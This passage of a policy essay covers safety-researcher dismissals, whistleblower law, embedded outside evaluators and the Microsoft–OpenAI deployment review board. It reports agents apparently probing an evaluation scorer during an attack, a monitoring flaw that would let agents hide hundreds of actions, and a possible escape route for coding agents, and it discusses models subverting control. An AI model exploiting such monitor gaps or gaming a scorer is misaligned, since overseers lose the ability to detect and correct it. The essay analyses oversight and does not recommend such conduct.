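The researchers say the company gave them narrower reasons. Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Balesni said he was told he talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email.

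On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and a third body, the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak and colleagues deny the accusations one by one:

- **Outside contacts.** They say they did not knowingly go beyond their jobs. Korbak followed the company's policies as they then stood, while staff were still writing the rules for an unprecedented investigation. Balesni was working on commitments between companies to keep models monitorable. He discussed this work with directors and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
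- **The executive's email.** OpenAI had given Wang access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, and they did not. She later opened a sensitive message by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again.
- **Leaks to the press.** They were not the source for a September article in *The Information* about Astra's monitorability, which they say harmed their own work. They did not tell the media about their dismissals either.
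- **A board memo.** They had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them, so they had had no chance to answer.

The letter ends with three recommendations. OpenAI should keep its September promise to embed outside assessors and not use the dismissals as an excuse to abandon it. OpenAI should preserve monitorability, and neither it nor its rivals should reduce monitorability further while they depend on it for safety. OpenAI should support open discussion between its researchers and outside experts, with clear rules on what staff may do.

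OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". In their statement, quoted by Financial Express, they said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors, agreed that monitorability needed a commitment from the whole industry, and promised to remain forgiving of good-faith mistakes. The statement did not describe the further breach or set out rules for working with outsiders.

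Balesni said OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Wang warned former colleagues that they "could be next, without being told why" (Engadget, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

The public evidence fits both accounts. An employer that has found a serious breach may have legal and ethical reasons not to describe it, as thezvi acknowledges, but one that wanted to get rid of three critics would also prefer a vague explanation. The disappearing messages don't settle the matter, because people use that setting both to hide leaks and for ordinary privacy, and the deleted messages can't be checked. It would help most to have a written finding for each researcher that names the rule and the date, which OpenAI could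 give to an independent reviewer without publishing it.

Employees who remain must guess which account is true. According to thezvi, OpenAI would have expressed support for the three recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them, so staff will be reassured only when they see it tolerate open criticism at inconvenient times. This seems right, because even a justified dismissal could silence the evaluator at Kestrel's developer if all she knows is that her colleague talked to METR in September and was out of a job by October.

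In their letter, the House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, called the three "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. The lawmakers gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions. They described OpenAI's pause on its most capable models as still in force and asked the company to maintain it until independent oversight was in place.

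### Secrecy and unclear rules

OpenAI has good reasons to restrict what safety staff tell outsiders. Thieves and foreign governments want its models, and the best evidence that a model is dangerous is often harmful in the wrong hands. The evaluator would need to show working attacks to prove that Kestrel's filter fails, and a careless recipient could pass those attacks to someone who would use them.

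Governments may soon demand stricter controls. On 29 September, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill covering companies whose Pentagon AI contracts total at least $100 million, if they or their model suppliers spend heavily on AI research. These contractors would have to report how they vet staff, limit access and guard against insiders, and recertify this information at least every 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). They would also have to report an acute national security risk within 72 hours. Vincent (2026) describes the bill as a way to expand the Pentagon's oversight of commercial models in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. A company under these duties would probably watch its researchers' outside conversations more closely.

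The argument against unclear rules is based on the employee's incentives. Suppose an evaluator has $2 million in shares that she would lose if dismissed, and thinks a call to an outside expert carries a one-in-fifty risk of dismissal. Her expected loss from each call is $40,000, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. A prudent person would make very few such calls, even if the company would have approved of nearly all of them.

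These arguments conflict less than they appear to, because a company's rules can be both strict and clear. Kestrel's developer could let evaluators disclose test scores to named outside experts, forbid them to disclose working attacks without approval, and require them to use a channel that keeps records. The evaluator might be allowed to disclose less than before, but she would not risk her shares by disclosing what the rules permit.

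A company cannot write every rule in advance. If the policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still changing while Korbak worked on it, even a careful lawyer might not have known where the limits were. A company could name an official to answer each request within a day and record the answer, so that both sides could refer to it later. Managers could then read what staff tell outsiders about them, but the company could reduce that problem by giving the records to its auditors and letting managers see them only during a formal investigation.

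Secrecy rules can also weaken security by stopping people from reporting lapses that a thief could exploit. Aschenbrenner says he went to the board because he thought security was too weak.

### What whistleblower law covers

American law protects private-sector safety staff unevenly. No single federal statute covers all whistleblowers. The federal law that protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" applies only to government employees, while most protections for private workers cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, though Sayidali and colleagues note that New York is an exception.

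California's SB 53, a frontier AI law in force since January 2026, added protection for some safety staff. It also requires large developers to let them report concerns internally and anonymously. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and tell its directors about reports at least quarterly. This gives Kestrel's evaluator a route to the board, but a quarterly summary could arrive well after the launch.

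From August 2026, the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive also protects people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act. The US Congress has not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

| Law | Workers | Disclosures | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's rules on frontier AI | The state attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, and colleagues with power to investigate |
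| EU directive | Employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act and other EU laws the directive lists | The employer or public authorities, and the public in limited circumstances |
| Federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, and failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | The employer, federal authorities and Congress |

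Suppose Kestrel's launch breaks no law, and the evaluator tells California's attorney general about the filter. SB 53 covers her because of her job, but it might not cover a product engineer who noticed the same fault. To count as catastrophic under the law, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also come from one of several listed causes, such as expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If criminals direct Kestrel's attacks themselves, the risk might therefore fall outside the definition even if the damage is enormous.

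She may do better to argue that the launch is unlawful. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. If Kestrel's developer had promised that its filter would stop 98 per cent of attacks, releasing one that stops 80 per cent would break the law, and she could report it however small the danger. A promise to "sufficiently minimize" the risk would help her less, because the company could say it had done so. She needs only reasonable cause to believe there was a breach, but a vague framework makes even that harder to show. Vague frameworks therefore weaken legal protection for dissent and also give executives more discretion.

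The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so releasing Kestrel with an inadequate filter might breach it. The evaluator would be protected if she had reasonable grounds to believe her report was true. The directive even protects some disclosures to the press, for instance when the public faces imminent danger. But it works through the national laws of EU countries, so an employee dismissed in San Francisco would probably find it hard to use.

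The federal bill fits her case best because she could report the company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" without identifying any illegal act. Attack logs showing that one attempt in five succeeded are very specific evidence. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read "substantial and specific danger" as requiring a catastrophe. A researcher who only suspected that a model was hiding its aims would have a weaker claim.

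An employee whose company retaliated against her could win back her job and double the pay she had lost, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Getting her job back would also protect her unvested shares. But it would not restore her colleagues' trust, and an evaluator has little influence over the next release if her colleagues don't share information with her.

None of these laws clearly covers the October dismissals. METR is not a public authority, so talking to it would not normally count as a protected disclosure under SB 53 or the federal bill. The three researchers also say they were doing their jobs, which is different from blowing the whistle. SB 53 could still apply if they had warned their managers about a catastrophic danger. If they showed that such a warning contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed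 them anyway.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill on 15 May 2025. It had co-sponsors from both parties and was referred to the Senate committee that deals with labour, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups in favour. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

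Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Grassley's bill must pass by early January 2027 or start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress. Another pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, could affect California's SB 53. Its original version would replace state laws on frontier safety with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Lau and colleagues cite a report that one of the bill's authors is revising it to override only weaker state laws. Whether SB 53's protection for employees would survive depends on the final wording.

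### Pacing the Frontier

Employees can also protect themselves by acting together. In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to slow the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. Wang, who coined the term "pacing", counted 1,386 signatories and guessed that they made up 8 to 10 per cent of the staff at frontier developers. By the dismissed researchers' count, 394 of the signatories, or about 28 per cent, worked at OpenAI.

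It is much harder for a company to dismiss 394 people than to quietly dismiss one critic. Employees could also see from the letter how many colleagues shared their worries, which matters if they had been keeping quiet because they thought they were alone. The organisers of such a letter are more exposed than those who sign it. Wang's dismissal may make others less willing to organise another letter, whatever OpenAI's reasons for it.

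The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" asked the government to act but did not threaten to stop work. If they had refused to train a particular model, their employers would have had to respond within days. The 2023 letter that helped bring Altman back to OpenAI had more force because nearly all of the company's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft.

Some executives of the leading companies have since called for slower development too, KJZZ reported. The signatories welcome their support, but it puts the companies at fairly little disadvantage, because a government slowdown would bind their rivals as well. Kestrel's evaluator, however, wants her company to wait while its rivals carry on, so an executive could sincerely endorse the letter and still launch on 1 June.

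## Outside assessors and legal duties

Kestrel's evaluator would find it easier to make her company wait if someone outside it had found the same fault. If a nonprofit had tested the filter in May and also found that one attack in five got through, the chief executive could no longer attribute the result to her caution or suppress it by reassigning her. A law that imposed a large fine on developers for failing to act on their own safety findings could also help, because the company's lawyers might then argue her case.

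An assessor can also weaken a safety team. A chief executive who is briefed by an assessor depends less on the company's own staff, which in Aghion and Tirole's model reduces the team's real authority. This doesn't harm the public if the chief executive uses the knowledge well. But the company might then cut its own evaluators because it can bring in outsiders for a few weeks at a time, and outsiders won't hear about plans researchers make while they are away, such as which data to use.

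A narrow review can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose one model in five has a serious hidden fault. An assessor with full access would find 80 per cent of such faults, one with limited access would find 20 per cent, and neither raises false alarms. A clean report should lower the estimated chance of a fault from 20 per cent to about 5 per cent if the assessor had full access, but only to about 17 per cent if access was limited. In either case, the company could announce that independent experts had found no serious fault. If Kestrel's head of safety still objected, the chief executive could quote the experts against her.

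The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes two kinds of outside assessment. Confirmatory assessments check how a developer did its own tests and whether those tests support its conclusions. Robustness assessments use independent methods. A confirmatory assessment would help the head of safety if executives claimed that her staff had botched the tests, while a robustness assessment is more likely to reveal something her staff had missed.

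Until 2026, outsiders mostly tested models rather than companies. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4. The GPT-5 evaluations covered subjects such as deception, hacking and planning laboratory work. These tests can show that a model is dangerous, but not whether anyone in the company acted on the results. To find that out, an assessor needs access to the company's staff, records and internal systems as well as the model. An embedded assessor, who works inside the company, is supposed to have all of this access.

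### METR's summer at OpenAI

METR tried two versions of this arrangement in the summer of 2026. In the first, two of its staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) They had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

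The investigation still produced an outside account of OpenAI's worst incident, which the company's own staff could not have supplied. METR reported on 26 August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be looking for information on how the evaluation's scorer worked. But the team had only six days, which was not enough time to properly check a finding that depended on AI agents reading the logs of other AI agents.

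The second project tested OpenAI's monitoring system. METR and Redwood Research each sent one person between 21 July and 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and lent them devices that never left the building. The two evaluators found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, and a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to escape security limits and use all of their users' permissions.

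OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact it, and the assessors could not independently disclose the redactions. The company said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

The confidential 61-page version was probably more useful to OpenAI's safety staff, because it told them what to repair. The public summary could have helped them if executives had postponed the repairs, because staff could have pointed to a published finding that customers and lawmakers would ask about. Executives would have much less to explain if they ignored findings that appeared only in the confidential version.

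### Anthropic's three tiers

In his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei proposed that developers embed outside evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Korbak and colleagues, the three researchers OpenAI dismissed soon afterwards, describe the promise as one of "ongoing, employee-like access".

The two companies then had to negotiate contracts, and publication was a major difficulty. Reuters reported in October that both companies, fearing leaks of trade secrets, had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

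On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They will publish their findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. An engineer who tells METR something awkward can therefore cite that encouragement.

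METR has the highest of three levels of access. Assessors at the lowest level answer narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic may expand SecureBio's rights after that review.

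Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture (its basic internal design). The first two exclusions are ordinary, but the third could matter a lot because some designs may make a model's reasoning harder to read. METR could still measure whether a new model was harder to monitor, but it might not be able to tell why, or whether the next design would be worse.

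Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they assess, but equity is only one source of influence. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, its commercial partner, and experts have objected that developers choose their own reviewers. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. The comparison holds for access, but a bank has less power over its inspectors because it cannot choose or remove them.

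### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods people use to align and control them, or to control their successors. They have to judge four claims:

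1. Training did not encourage such behaviour.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can examine code, datasets, training records and the reasoning that models wrote during training, and can question partly trained versions. The agreement limits this access to particular claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, endangers security or exposes intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

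The rules on conversations are stricter. Apollo may have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If another employee approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation. A report can include what an employee tells Apollo only if Apollo establishes it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it.

If an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week in March, Apollo cannot report what she said. It can publish the fact if it finds the gap in the logs. If it finds no logs, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and a careful assessor would want corroboration anyway. But the procedure could also show managers which employee had talked to Apollo, a few weeks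 after OpenAI dismissed the man who had been METR's technical contact.

The other agreements are narrower or less independent. METR can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and look for misbehaviour that the company's tests missed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. Transluce, a research lab, has six weeks to examine how good OpenAI's alignment evaluations are and what they leave out. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The blogger thezvi, who quotes OpenAI's announcement at length, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

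| Assessor | Task | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess the company's risks, incidents and practices | Its findings, with narrow redactions it can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review one chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Judge four claims about models subverting control, over four months | Two reports; it can explain how redactions affect them |
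| METR at OpenAI | Find misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Examine alignment evaluations for six weeks | Findings, except on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse models' internal workings during training | General lessons and findings |

### Was this employee-like access?

An employee at OpenAI can talk to any colleague and read the company's Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors could see Slack and only two seemed to be allowed to talk to staff. She said interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing." Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

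OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio. The company added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

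This is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but Altman had promised more than a pilot. A developer that has never hosted assessors has good reason to begin with a few people and a short list of questions. Most of the critics do not dispute the quality of the groups OpenAI chose, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode called the agreements reasonable collaborations if better ones follow. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, concluded that Altman's promise was "just an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. His colleague Mikita Balesni recalled that auditors were already haggling with OpenAI over small improvements in access during his last week at the company, and that nobody could explain why this was necessary after Altman's pledge.

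As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This may be the most serious gap for OpenAI's safety team. If the chief executive overruled the Safety Advisory Group on a release, an assessor studying reinforcement learning would have no reason to look at the decision. METR's work at Anthropic does cover that company's practices. The closest equivalent at OpenAI is a second Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect releases.

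In early December, Apollo complained that its access was narrower than the agreed task required. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as only "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI planned to give at the start. Chen said that assessors had access to the company's largest training run, including transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused.

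Both descriptions could be accurate, since OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run may be just one part of one model's training and also the part most worth studying. Records of that run could show whether training rewarded subversion, and perhaps whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. They cannot be used to test the third claim, which is about what models did while OpenAI's staff were using them for everyday work. OpenAI may provide evidence on that claim later, because the assessment has two stages.

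Nightingale expects that Apollo will have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That would be disappointing, but much better than a vague statement that Apollo had found no subversion. Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly what it could not examine, and Meinke's complaint suggests that Apollo is willing to risk annoying its host. Without that right, OpenAI's safety staff might have to argue against a reassuring report whose limits Apollo wasn't free to describe.

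### Duties to publish and duties to obey

An outside assessor gets only the access that the developer has agreed to by contract, whereas a legal duty applies whether or not the developer agrees. Legal duties differ greatly in how much power they give a safety team. A law might require Kestrel's developer to publish its safety framework, to comply with that framework, or to keep Kestrel off the market if the developer's own staff find the risk unacceptable. Only the last requirement would give the head of safety something close to a veto.

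California's SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe, among other things, the internal governance practices that ensure staff carry it out and how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. But it does not require that the head of safety have any particular power, or that outside assessors see anything in particular. A developer that honestly described a weak procedure and followed it would probably comply.

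SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models. This could give even an advisory memo some force. If the chief executive announced that Kestrel's safeguards had removed any such risk while he had a memo on his desk describing the opposite, the memo would be evidence against him. (A company's lawyers might respond by asking evaluators to write less down, which would be bad for safety.)

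The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final act, negotiated with the governor, dropped that prohibition and came much closer to California's approach of frameworks and disclosure. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original rule would have let Kestrel's head of safety argue that the launch was illegal because it was dangerous. Under the final version, she has to show that the launch breaks the company's framework or one of the act's other requirements.

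The European Union's rules have the most to say about how a company organises safety work. The AI Act's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way for developers to meet their duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the duties in the Act bind them either way. Signatories make three commitments about responsibility within the company:

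- **Responsibility.** They assign people to oversee systemic risk, to own it, to support and monitor its management, and to provide assurance that the arrangements work. The last of these jobs resembles internal audit.
- **Resources.** They give those people appropriate staff, money, information and computing power.
- **Risk culture.** They encourage staff to challenge decisions about risk, and give assessors enough independence and suitable incentives to be unbiased.

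A safety team could cite these commitments in disputes that SB 53 barely covers. When OpenAI refused Superalignment's requests for compute, the team had only a vague promise from the company's own executives. A team in the same position at a signatory could now ask whether its resources were appropriate under the Code. That standard is still vague, and a regulator might accept a much smaller share of compute than 20 per cent, but the company would have to justify the amount to someone outside it.

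METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the Code and SB 53 into a sample policy. The developer begins assessing risk when pre-training starts. Staff run lighter tests each time effective compute doubles, and before the model gets new tools or new teams get access to it. The full assessment comes before release and whenever the model changes materially. Outside evaluators receive the most capable versions, including ones with minimal safeguards, unless the model is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed. A schedule like this would bring in Kestrel's evaluators long before May. METR warns that its example may not fully comply with either set of rules and does not reduce the risks to acceptable levels.

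The sample policy also contains a duty to obey the company's risk finding. Development, release or use may proceed only when the company considers the risk acceptable, and the Code sets the same condition for its signatories. This duty is stronger than anything in SB 53, but the company makes the finding itself and decides who within it does so. If the rules let the chief executive accept residual risks, as OpenAI's do, he can find Kestrel acceptable against his safety team's advice and comply by following his own finding. The head of safety could best argue that he had no reasonable basis for it, but she would need a regulator willing to examine the evidence.

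| Law | In force | Main duty to publish | Duty to follow its own rules or findings | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Comply with the framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Safety framework | Comply with the framework | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
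| EU AI Act, with the Code for signatories | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary | Under the Code, proceed only if the company finds the risk acceptable | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The penalties affect how seriously a chief executive takes these duties. SB 53's main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine of $1 million for a single violation is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, or less than a day's sales. If a two-week delay to Kestrel would cost $10 million, a chief executive who cared only about money would launch and pay the fine. The real deterrent is larger, because he would also have to consider fines for several violations at once, lawsuits and bad publicity. Of the three fines, only the European one grows with the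 company. For a developer with €10 billion in turnover it could reach €300 million, far more than the delay would cost.

A fine also has to be likely. Regulators can't easily tell from outside that a company ignored its safety team, but an embedded assessor who is allowed to publish findings on the developer's practices could show them where to look. This probably wouldn't work if the assessor were confined to one training run.

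### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. They agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press story *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, but Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it.

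In principle, these three measures would help a safety team considerably. Controls would define the team's role in a decision, an auditor could check whether executives respected that role, and a board committee could hear the team's objections. How much they help in practice depends on details that each company can decide, such as whether the auditor may publish and whether the committee can stop a launch, a power OpenAI's board committee already had.

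Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access in October. OpenAI also cited it in November, describing its commitment as independent assessments of its safety controls. ITPro took this as an admission that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act, while thezvi wrote that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. The accord has no penalties, so thezvi is right that OpenAI was not legally forced to act, but doing nothing would have been awkward for a company that had signed a public agreement with the president.

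The accord may also have made it easier for OpenAI to do less than Altman had promised. He pledged employee-like access on 12 September, and 17 days later the company signed the accord, which called only for independent assessment. As thezvi notes, OpenAI's November announcement cited the accord and did not mention the pledge. The four pilots plausibly satisfy the accord, so OpenAI could say it had met its commitment to the White House even though its assessors still had no access to Slack.

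## The joint safety board of Microsoft and OpenAI

Unlike an outside assessor, Microsoft has been able to release OpenAI's models as well as test them. In return for its investment, it gained the right to use OpenAI's technology in its own products, including the Bing search engine, according to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*. If Kestrel's developer had a partner like this, the partner might launch the model on 1 June even if the head of safety persuaded her own chief executive to wait for a better filter.

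Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review frontier models before release. Most of what the public knows about its decisions comes from a resignation, a book and a lawsuit.

### What Microsoft disclosed

Microsoft (2023) described the DSB in a document for the British government's AI Safety Summit. A model that reached a capability threshold jointly defined by the two companies had to go to the DSB before its first release or "downstream deployment", which presumably includes use in a partner's product. Staff documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks. The documents could include results from outside evaluations and from adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The review also covered the model's capabilities.

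Microsoft wrote that the DSB's processes dated to 2021 and that the companies had used them on several frontier models, including GPT-4. After the joint review, Microsoft alone reviewed the model again as part of a finished product. This is sensible, since a product can have safeguards that the model alone lacks.

Neither company has published the DSB's members, thresholds, voting rules or way of resolving disagreements. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can leave a dispute to the chief executive, but Microsoft and OpenAI have no common chief executive. If Kestrel's developer shared the model with a search company and they set up a similar board, the outcome of a disagreement would depend on the rule they had adopted for resolving it.

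| Rule | The search company wants to launch, the developer objects | The developer wants to launch, the search company objects |
|---|---|---|
| Both must consent | Nobody launches | Nobody launches |
| The developer has the final word | Nobody launches | The developer launches |
| Each decides for its own products | The search company launches | The developer launches |

Microsoft's description is compatible with all three rules. If both companies had to consent, OpenAI's safety staff could have had some influence over Bing through the DSB. If each company decided for itself, the DSB only advised the two companies.

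### The trial in India

In November 2022, Microsoft was publicly testing a Bing chatbot that already had some of the problems it later became notorious for, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. Fortune (2023) recounts that the chatbot told a user in India that he was "alone and powerless" and that nobody would believe him if he reported it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently resigned from OpenAI, described the trial in a June 2024 *New York Times* article by Kevin Roose, reposted by JL (2024). He said he had been told that Microsoft tested a version of Bing containing the unreleased GPT-4 without the DSB's approval. The DSB learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users and, according to Kokotajlo, then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely.

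Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he confirmed that they had. Bing had run "a small flight" (a limited trial) that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. The DSB had not reviewed the trial beforehand but approved it later. The OpenAI statement Roose quotes defends the company's safety record in general terms.

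This is the best established of the reported breaches, because Microsoft eventually admitted it. Kokotajlo's account of how the DSB reacted is less well established, since he doesn't seem to have been a member of the board. We also don't know whether the hostile replies came from OpenAI's model, because the trial was small and used that model's results alongside others.

If Shaw's denial was an honest mistake, Microsoft could not readily tell which model it had tested on the public a year and a half earlier. This is a different worry from a deliberate breach, because a company that doesn't track where it uses a shared model can break the review rule without noticing, and so fail to report it. Microsoft was also slow to tell the public. Semafor complained in February 2023 that the company had not at first disclosed the Indian test or what it might have learned there.

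Shaw's statements also leave some doubt about what the rules were. He said that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved Microsoft's first release of GPT-4 technology, in early 2023, but Microsoft had said that the DSB's processes dated from 2021. Both could be true if the review process is older than the board that now runs it. In that case, it is unclear which rules Microsoft broke in India.

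### Bing's early launch

Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023, about a month before OpenAI released GPT-4 itself. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Lokmat Times (2023), OpenAI had urged Microsoft to move slowly, warning that reducing the chatbot's inaccurate and strange responses might take time, but Microsoft went ahead. The chatbot soon unsettled several journalists, and Microsoft limited conversations to five turns.

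After Roose's disturbing conversation, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told him that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Long conversations with real users do bring out behaviour that testers miss, but Microsoft had already run a public trial, and at least one user in India had found much the same behaviour. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*, OpenAI had specifically flagged "inaccurate or bizarre" responses.

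Microsoft defended itself more fully in its document for the summit. Its staff had tested the model extensively with OpenAI, then tested the chatbot in several rounds, and released it gradually so that they could correct problems before more people used it. These precautions probably reduced the harm, but they don't explain why Microsoft thought the chatbot was ready when OpenAI, which had built the model, apparently did not.

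Shaw said the DSB's predecessor had approved this release, so the evidence does not show that Microsoft defied a joint decision. The reported events fit a rule under which each company decides for its own products, which would have left OpenAI's representatives no power to refuse. They may instead have had a veto and chosen not to use it against OpenAI's largest investor, despite their colleagues' warnings. For Kestrel, either explanation would mean that the head of safety's warning reached the partner but had no effect.

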